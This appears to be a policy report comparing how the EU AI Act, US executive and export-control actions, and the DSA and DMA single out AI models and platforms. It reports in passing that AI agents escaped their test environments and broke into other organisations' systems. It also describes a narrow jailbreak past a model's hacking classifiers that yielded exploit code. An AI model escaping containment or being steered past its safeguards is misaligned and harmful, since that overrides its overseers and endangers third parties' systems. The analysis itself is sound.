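The provider may attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The most obvious argument is that the model isn't very capable. The guidelines ask for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and advise providers to add details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. Larkfield could reasonably make this argument for its model that writes pleasant prose in forty languages, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, if the model scored far below the best models on everything else.

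Larkfield would find it much harder to get Heron out of the class. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model, so arguing that Heron refuses to help hackers would not work. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce that risk.

The Commission wants arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 2 × 10^26. The provider's duties continue during the review and end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provider must keep complying however long the Commission takes.

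Under the Act, a provider should submit its arguments against the presumption with its notification, when it may know little about what its model will be able to do. The Commission has softened this by agreeing to consider information submitted later. Even if the provider's objection succeeds, it must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model.

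### Is capability enough?

Article 3 of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products and services built on a model. Under the separate test in Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. It is therefore unclear whether a highly capable model belongs in the class automatically, or only if it also presents the kind of risk defined in Article 3.

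Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high capability is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. Otherwise, they reason, a model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified this way merely for being among the most capable. They read Article 51 together with the definition of systemic risk, so that a model must also present a significant risk that can spread.

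The Commission takes the opposite view in its guidelines, under which a model joins the class as soon as it has the capabilities. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, tend to support this view. Under recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

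Article 52 supports both sides of the question of whether high capability alone puts a model in the systemic-risk class. It lets a provider show that a model meets the capability requirement but presents no systemic risk, which would make no sense if the two were the same thing. But the provider has to show this, and can do so only "exceptionally", so the most natural reading is that a capable model is in the class unless its provider proves otherwise.

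The difference could matter in a dispute over a fine. Suppose Larkfield never objected to Heron's classification and the Commission later fines it for neglecting the heavier duties. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, Larkfield could reply that nobody showed that Heron presents a systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, Larkfield missed its chance to object. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

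Hacker and colleagues have a deeper objection to the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. They reluctantly conclude that it limits systemic risks to those that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. A harm that old and new models cause equally does not qualify, however bad it is. One of their examples is the use of image models, none of them at the frontier, to make fake nude pictures of real people. They also share the objection that, under a relative threshold, a model can leave the class without becoming safer.

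They would have the Act define systemic risk without reference to the frontier, and state separately which models carry the heavier duties. Legislators could still cover only models above a compute or capability line, to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement, without implying that the rest are safe. This seems right, and it would require little change, since the line could stay where it is.

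### Naming a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to recital 113, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, alerts are meant to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about models that may belong in the class. They supplement the office's own monitoring. After an alert under Article 90, the Commission still has to decide whether to put the model in the class.

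The Commission can also designate a model that was already above the threshold but whose provider failed to report it. The duties then date back to when the model met the requirement, and the Commission may fine the provider for not reporting it. When the Commission instead designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for such a decision. This is how they might apply to Wren:

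| Annex XIII criterion | Wren |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Few, which counts against naming it |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Modest in size, but well chosen, since Heron wrote much of it |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the presumption |
| (d) Kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Text and code, where larger models are stronger overall |
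| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Nearly as good as Heron at finding security holes |
| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumed if 12,000 EU firms sign up |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No set number |

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and sets no passing score, so designation works as a standard rather than a rule. Three of the seven criteria concern the size of the model or its training, so a small model will do badly on them almost by definition. The case for naming Wren would rest mainly on criterion (e). The Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

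The Act doesn't settle whether the Commission can name a model because of its user numbers alone. Article 51 lets the Commission name a model with equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and recital 111 likewise treats wide reach as an alternative to high capability. On that wording, the Commission could name a mediocre model that 12,000 European firms use. But the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model doesn't have, so the provider would have a good argument against the decision in court.

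The number of registered users is also an uncertain measure of a model's reach. If Larkfield published Wren's weights, thousands of firms could run the model on their own machines without registering. The Commission would then need other evidence of how widely firms used it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission designated the model Wren on 1 March 2027, its provider, Larkfield, could apply from 1 September. If the Commission reassessed Wren and kept the designation on 1 December, Larkfield could apply again from 1 June 2028. The Commission must consider each request but can decline to reassess the model. Because the reasons must be new, Larkfield cannot use a request to argue that the original decision was wrong.

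The Commission must also publish and maintain an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. New York requires large developers to register, whereas the EU lists models, so the startup adapting Osprey could look up that model and see whether the heavier duties might follow.

### The record to December 2026

The duty to notify and the power to designate have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during that year. However, it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the alerts were unavailable for ten of the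 twelve months.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats everything built from one pre-training run as the same model, so it accepts that a version released today may still qualify for this transition period if its provider pre-trained it early enough.

The public can see little of how classification works in practice. Providers file notifications and requests for reassessment through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement in August, did not name any provider that had notified it, any successful objection or any model designated below the threshold. The Commission's page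 on the scientific panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control of AI models, but no qualified alert.

Finding a model like Wren takes people who can test it. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers began, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 also have to supervise the models above the threshold, though the providers of those models must notify the office. In August the office gained a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might alert it to a model it has not been notified of.

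Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

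The Commission first used these powers over containment, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

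*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The two cases may still help decide whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers such incidents, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

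The guidelines support the Commission's side. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and its provider should assess risks from then on. If the lawyers are right, Larkfield would have to notify the Commission about Osprey in March, before training began, but would have no duty to assess its risks until it put Osprey on the market. An escape during testing in May would happen before that duty began.

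## Models named one by one in the United States in 2026

The European Commission has not announced any designation below its threshold. The US federal government has not enforced a compute threshold since early 2025, and in June 2026 it began to deal with powerful models one at a time. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models that are good at hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models by name.

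### A threshold that developers cannot see

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

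The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the officials to choose those partners.

Suppose Larkfield wants to give Osprey to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 20 October. The 30 days count back from the earlier date, so officials could have the model from 1 September. Larkfield could refuse, because the order does not let agencies turn the scheme into a licensing requirement. But if the agencies ignored its question about Osprey, Larkfield could not use the order to sue them, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

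The Federal Register text is a little unclear about the director's role. It mentions the director's determination right after a clause about setting the threshold, and it does not separately name anyone to apply the threshold to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to both set and apply the threshold, and objects that no outside expert can then catch a mistake.

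A secret threshold could work like a class rule inside the NSA. Suppose the threshold is breaking into thirty of fifty practice networks. Staff would run the same test on Heron, Osprey and a rival's model, and designate each one that reached thirty. The agency would judge each model only by its score.

Larkfield's engineers can add up Osprey's training compute, but they can't look up the passing score or run the test, so the company can only find out whether Osprey is covered by asking. That removes the compliance gain that Kaplow expected from clear rules. Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA held Osprey and the rival's model to the same score, so for everyone except the people who run the test, the process amounts to individual designation.

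There is a fair argument for some secrecy, because a published test would show developers what to train for and show foreign intelligence services which abilities most worry the US government. But this is a much stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide what kind of ability the test measures.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would leave the tests classified but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already work for the defence department and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the whole window is only 30 days.

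The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. The report notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers do not take part or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the tests. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

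On 4 August officials showed the framework to invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have been working largely from memory.

The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. In September another report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who thought the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean".

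This definition differs from the order's, which refers to a score on cyber tests. The framework, as sources describe it, refers to national security risks in general and adds two further conditions. The classified score may determine what counts as a national security risk, but none of the people briefed has said so publicly.

Larkfield would struggle to apply the definition to its own models. Heron is closed-source and good at finding security holes, but it may not be state of the art if OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models. Wren would fall outside the framework if Larkfield published its weights, even if it were very good at hacking. The EU's AI Act does not exempt open-weight models that pose systemic risk.

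According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the voluntary scheme to open-weight models. This would do little about Chinese open-weight models, because a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

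During the 30 days, a company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they reportedly encouraged companies to bring models as close to release as possible. The order had offered to tell companies whether models still under development were covered, and that early notice is the main thing a company loses when the threshold is secret. If Larkfield brings Osprey only when it is nearly finished, it will already have planned the launch when it learns that the model is covered.

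The public cannot tell which models officials have designated, if any. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI had already rated Astra "critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, but Altman did not mention a designation by the NSA. Google also let the government see 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing the model in July, when the framework did not yet exist.

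In late August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If the NSA does see every model, the threshold would no longer determine which models officials examine, only which ones they ask to have held back.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. A large laboratory that commented on the draft has some idea of what officials want. If Larkfield had no invitation, it would not know when to come forward. Semafor reported industry concern that such firms might stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for the framework to be published. The White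 House had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions that outsiders could not answer.

### The letter of 12 June

While the agencies were still writing the framework, the Commerce Department acted under a different law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

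Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to bypass them. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a stated item. It sends them fairly regularly, usually to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment and about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter required a licence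 before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. Its older models stayed available.

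Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter gave no specific details. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the only evidence officials had offered was a verbal description of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

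Anthropic bases its defence on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of behaviours. It reported that testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable and found no universal jailbreak. It also argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly every new release in the industry if officials treated all companies alike.

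Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders had little to compare it with because the Commerce Department had published neither its letter nor its evidence when it acted.

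Still, the government's worry is easier to understand given that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic itself says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Only the safeguards keep anyone with a Fable account from using that ability, so even a small hole in them deserves attention. Anthropic says this particular hole led only to routine defensive work. The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic was addressing what the jailbreak had produced so far, while the government was worried about what someone might get out of the model next.

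### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several ways the letter stretched these provisions.

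Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The abandoned diffusion rule covered model weights, which a company can send abroad as a file. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but that was long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

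Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. When a customer in Canada types a question into Fable and reads the answer, the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. The department said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on ever since, that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

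The rule on military intelligence services applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. A licence requirement for Russian intelligence officers would have been an ordinary use of the rule, unlike one for a Canadian law office. A company that used Fable and has employees in Canada went to court to have the letter set aside.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether his department had followed the 2018 Act's process of consultation and public notice for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. A class rule would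 have settled most of these questions before anyone trained Fable, whereas a letter to one company leaves them to be asked afterwards.

### How the two models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. Lutnick did not mention Fable in the letter and reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

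So the model with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. This makes sense if the authority is judging the users as well as the model. Officials could review a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure, but they had no such list for the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable. The same underlying model was therefore acceptable for some users and restricted for others, a distinction that a threshold based on training compute can't make.

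The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

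When Lutnick announced the decision, he said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Critics later used this wording against him.

Safeguards cannot get a model out of the EU's systemic-risk class, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards led the Commerce Department to place the model under control, and a better classifier helped to get the control lifted. The treatment differs because the Commission uses its class to decide who must manage risks over the long term, while the Commerce Department wanted to close one route to a specific danger.

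### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, received similar treatment, but without a letter. In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government.

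Altman told his staff that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

Officials cited no statute and published no test result. A source told Axios the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. That phrase turns a decision about one named model into a rough class. Once officials have restricted Mythos, developers of similar models can expect the same treatment, much as a court's ruling guides later decisions in similar cases. But courts publish their reasons. Larkfield would not know whether Heron is Mythos-like, because nobody outside the government knows which of Mythos's abilities matter or how closely another model has to match them.

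### Emergency action or unpublished licensing

Supporters of the government's actions can argue that it had few alternatives. State laws on frontier models mostly require documents and reports, and no federal statute lets an agency halt the release of a dangerous model. Just Security's analysis concedes that one-off private directives may be the department's only tool unless the administration is willing to consider broader safety rules. Mayer Brown adds that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, and that acting quickly in June did not rule out more precise controls later.

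On this reading, the case shows that individual designation can address a specific weakness in a way that a threshold cannot. Three days after a launch, officials learned of a jailbreak and imposed controls, which they lifted once the company had repaired the weakness. They could not have learned of the jailbreak from the model's total training compute. Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute and on clear technical grounds.

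The critics come from both left and right. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the executive order had created a "de facto" system of compulsory approval, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

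Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, is the longest version of the case. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because a company that has seen Fable disappear is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" review. It also warns that officials who choose trusted partners in secret could give only one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's release while allowing a competitor's. The paper links this risk to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February, but acknowledges that the action against Mythos may still have been legitimate.

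Its argument that the June letter is a stark contradiction of the executive order is weaker than it looks. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the section that sets up the voluntary scheme, and the letter was issued under the 2018 Act, so the two do not legally conflict. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created a licensing system in the order without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. This helps explain why the government used export control to impose a mandatory requirement.

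Some evidence suggests that fear drives companies to cooperate, but it is incomplete. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which fits the critics' account. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models off. A better test would be whether a company that turned down a review and released a Mythos-like model received a letter.

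The word "licensing" is literally accurate for Fable and Mythos, because the letter required a licence, but for other models it describes pressure more than law. Officials facing a new danger on the afternoon of Friday 12 June could not have been expected to publish criteria first. Urgency is a much weaker defence for the autumn, because by October they had had four months.

Mayer Brown suggests that once the department knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Developers could then check their models against the same criteria, and a class rule would replace the list of named models.

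Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into a real attack. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. However, companies would be scoring jailbreaks of their own models, and the government has not agreed to act on the scores.

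## Designating online platforms in the EU and the UK

The Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos by name without first publishing criteria. The European Commission has been designating online services since 2023 under two laws that set out the criteria and procedure in advance. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with harm that spreads through online services, such as illegal content. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, deals with companies that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers online. The UK passed its own digital markets law in 2024.

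The DSA and the DMA both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under the DSA, the Commission must list any platform or search engine that reaches the threshold, even if the provider shows that its service is harmless. Under the DMA, the threshold is one part of a rebuttable presumption, and the Commission can also name a company that falls short of it. Under both laws, the heavier duties begin some months after the decision that names the service.

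### Counting users under the DSA

Article 33 of the DSA, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. If the EU's population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust this threshold to keep it at a tenth of the population. Once the Commission designates a service, its provider must assess the service's systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The term "systemic risk" has a different meaning in the AI Act.

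The provider must first publish its own user numbers. The Commission then consults the country where the provider is based and decides whether to designate the platform. It may use the published numbers, the provider's answers to its questions or any other information it has. If it relies on anything other than the published numbers, it must give the provider 10 working days to respond. The Commission can still designate a platform whose provider publishes nothing. Article 33 sets no deadline for the decision, but the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the provider.

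Providers had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April, less than ten weeks later (*Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023). It designated three more in December 2023, three in 2024, none in 2025 and four in 2026, according to its list, updated on 6 November 2026. That makes 29 designations, of which 28 are still in force.

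The list puts Wikipedia, a non-profit encyclopedia with 151.1 million users, in the same tier as TikTok and Pornhub. This is arguably over-inclusive, but that does little harm if the main duty is to look for risks, because a provider that finds few has less to fix. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban or a licensing requirement.

Counting users is difficult because the total depends on what is included. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely over the threshold, and 132.5 million visits from people who were not logged in. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. The larger number puts Zalando well inside the class, but the smaller one would leave it out. The Commission may set a counting method in a further legal act, but most of the figures in its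 list come from the providers, and it reserves the right to question how they reached them.

Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, which has ruled on both cases. Zalando and the Amazon Store were still on the Commission's list in November 2026.

The Commission must also end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. So far this has happened once, to the pornography site Stripchat. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. The Commission still investigated Stripchat's conduct during the designation. It opened proceedings on the day it ended the designation and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

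Designation has led to fines, but slowly. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024, sent its first questions four weeks later, and opened proceedings in October. It fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026, almost two years after the designation. It fined AliExpress, which was designated in the first round, €550 million in July 2026, more than three years after designation.

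### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also designated Reddit and the games platform Roblox that day. All three had declared at least 45 million users, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They have until January 2027 to comply.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. They argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it could browse the web, which OpenAI was then about to allow. OpenAI has since built search into ChatGPT and has treated it as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine see ChatGPT's designation as confirmation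 that the DSA can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are only part of ChatGPT's total user base. It is unclear how the Commission will separate search from ChatGPT's other functions, since one conversation can include a web search, a poem and advice about a rash. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

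OpenAI's models did not trigger the designation, and their capabilities played no part in it. Suppose a company called Larkfield uses its model Heron in a public chatbot that searches the web, and 50 million people in the EU use the search function each month. The Commission would have to designate the chatbot. If Larkfield sold Heron only to 300 banks, which used it to look for security flaws in their own software, the DSA's top tier would not apply, even though Heron would be just as good at hacking. The AI Act's presumption would apply to Heron in both cases.

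A company can therefore have duties under both laws at once. Larkfield would have to test Heron and protect its weights because Heron is a model with systemic risk, and it would also have to assess the chatbot's effects on elections or children. These duties partly overlap, but a report written for one law would not satisfy the other.

### Gatekeepers and the right to object

The DMA applies only to ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The list does not name general-purpose chatbots. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices, so a chatbot that books train tickets fits the definition better than one that only explains the timetable.

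A company is a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and lasting position, or foreseeably will. These are vague standards, so the DMA attaches numbers to each:

| Requirement | Presumed if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
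| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched position | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all of the Digital Markets Act's quantitative thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the company must comply within six months of the decision.

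The three-year condition delays the presumption for a new product. Suppose investors value Larkfield at €90 billion, and it launches an assistant that first passes both user thresholds in 2026. The assistant would have to pass them again in 2027 and 2028 for the presumption to apply. Larkfield would then have until the end of February 2029 to notify the Commission, which would decide by about May, and the duties would begin around November 2029.

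The company may argue that "exceptionally", because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the underlying requirements. The Commission can reject weak arguments within the same 45 working days. If the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish in five months. The AI Act reuses much of this language for its own presumption. But the DMA's duties start only after designation, so a company with a plausible objection does not have to comply while the Commission investigates, whereas a provider that objects under the AI Act does.

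In September 2023, the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers. It also opened four investigations into companies' objections, according to EUbusiness. It accepted the objections concerning Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing and Edge. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its gatekeeper status before the General Court.

The DSA and the DMA use Bing's user count differently. Microsoft reports 119 million monthly users in the EU, which makes Bing a very large search engine under the DSA, and Microsoft cannot avoid this by arguing that people hardly depend on it. Under the DMA, Microsoft could make that argument, and it succeeded. The difference is reasonable because the laws have different purposes. Illegal content on Bing can reach 119 million people whatever its market share, but a business that Bing ranks badly can still find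 customers through Google Search, which has 364 million users.

The Commission may amend or repeal a DMA designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It must also review every gatekeeper at least once every three years. It has withdrawn the designation of Facebook Marketplace, but Meta's obligations for its other listed services did not depend on Marketplace.

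### Below the numbers: Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

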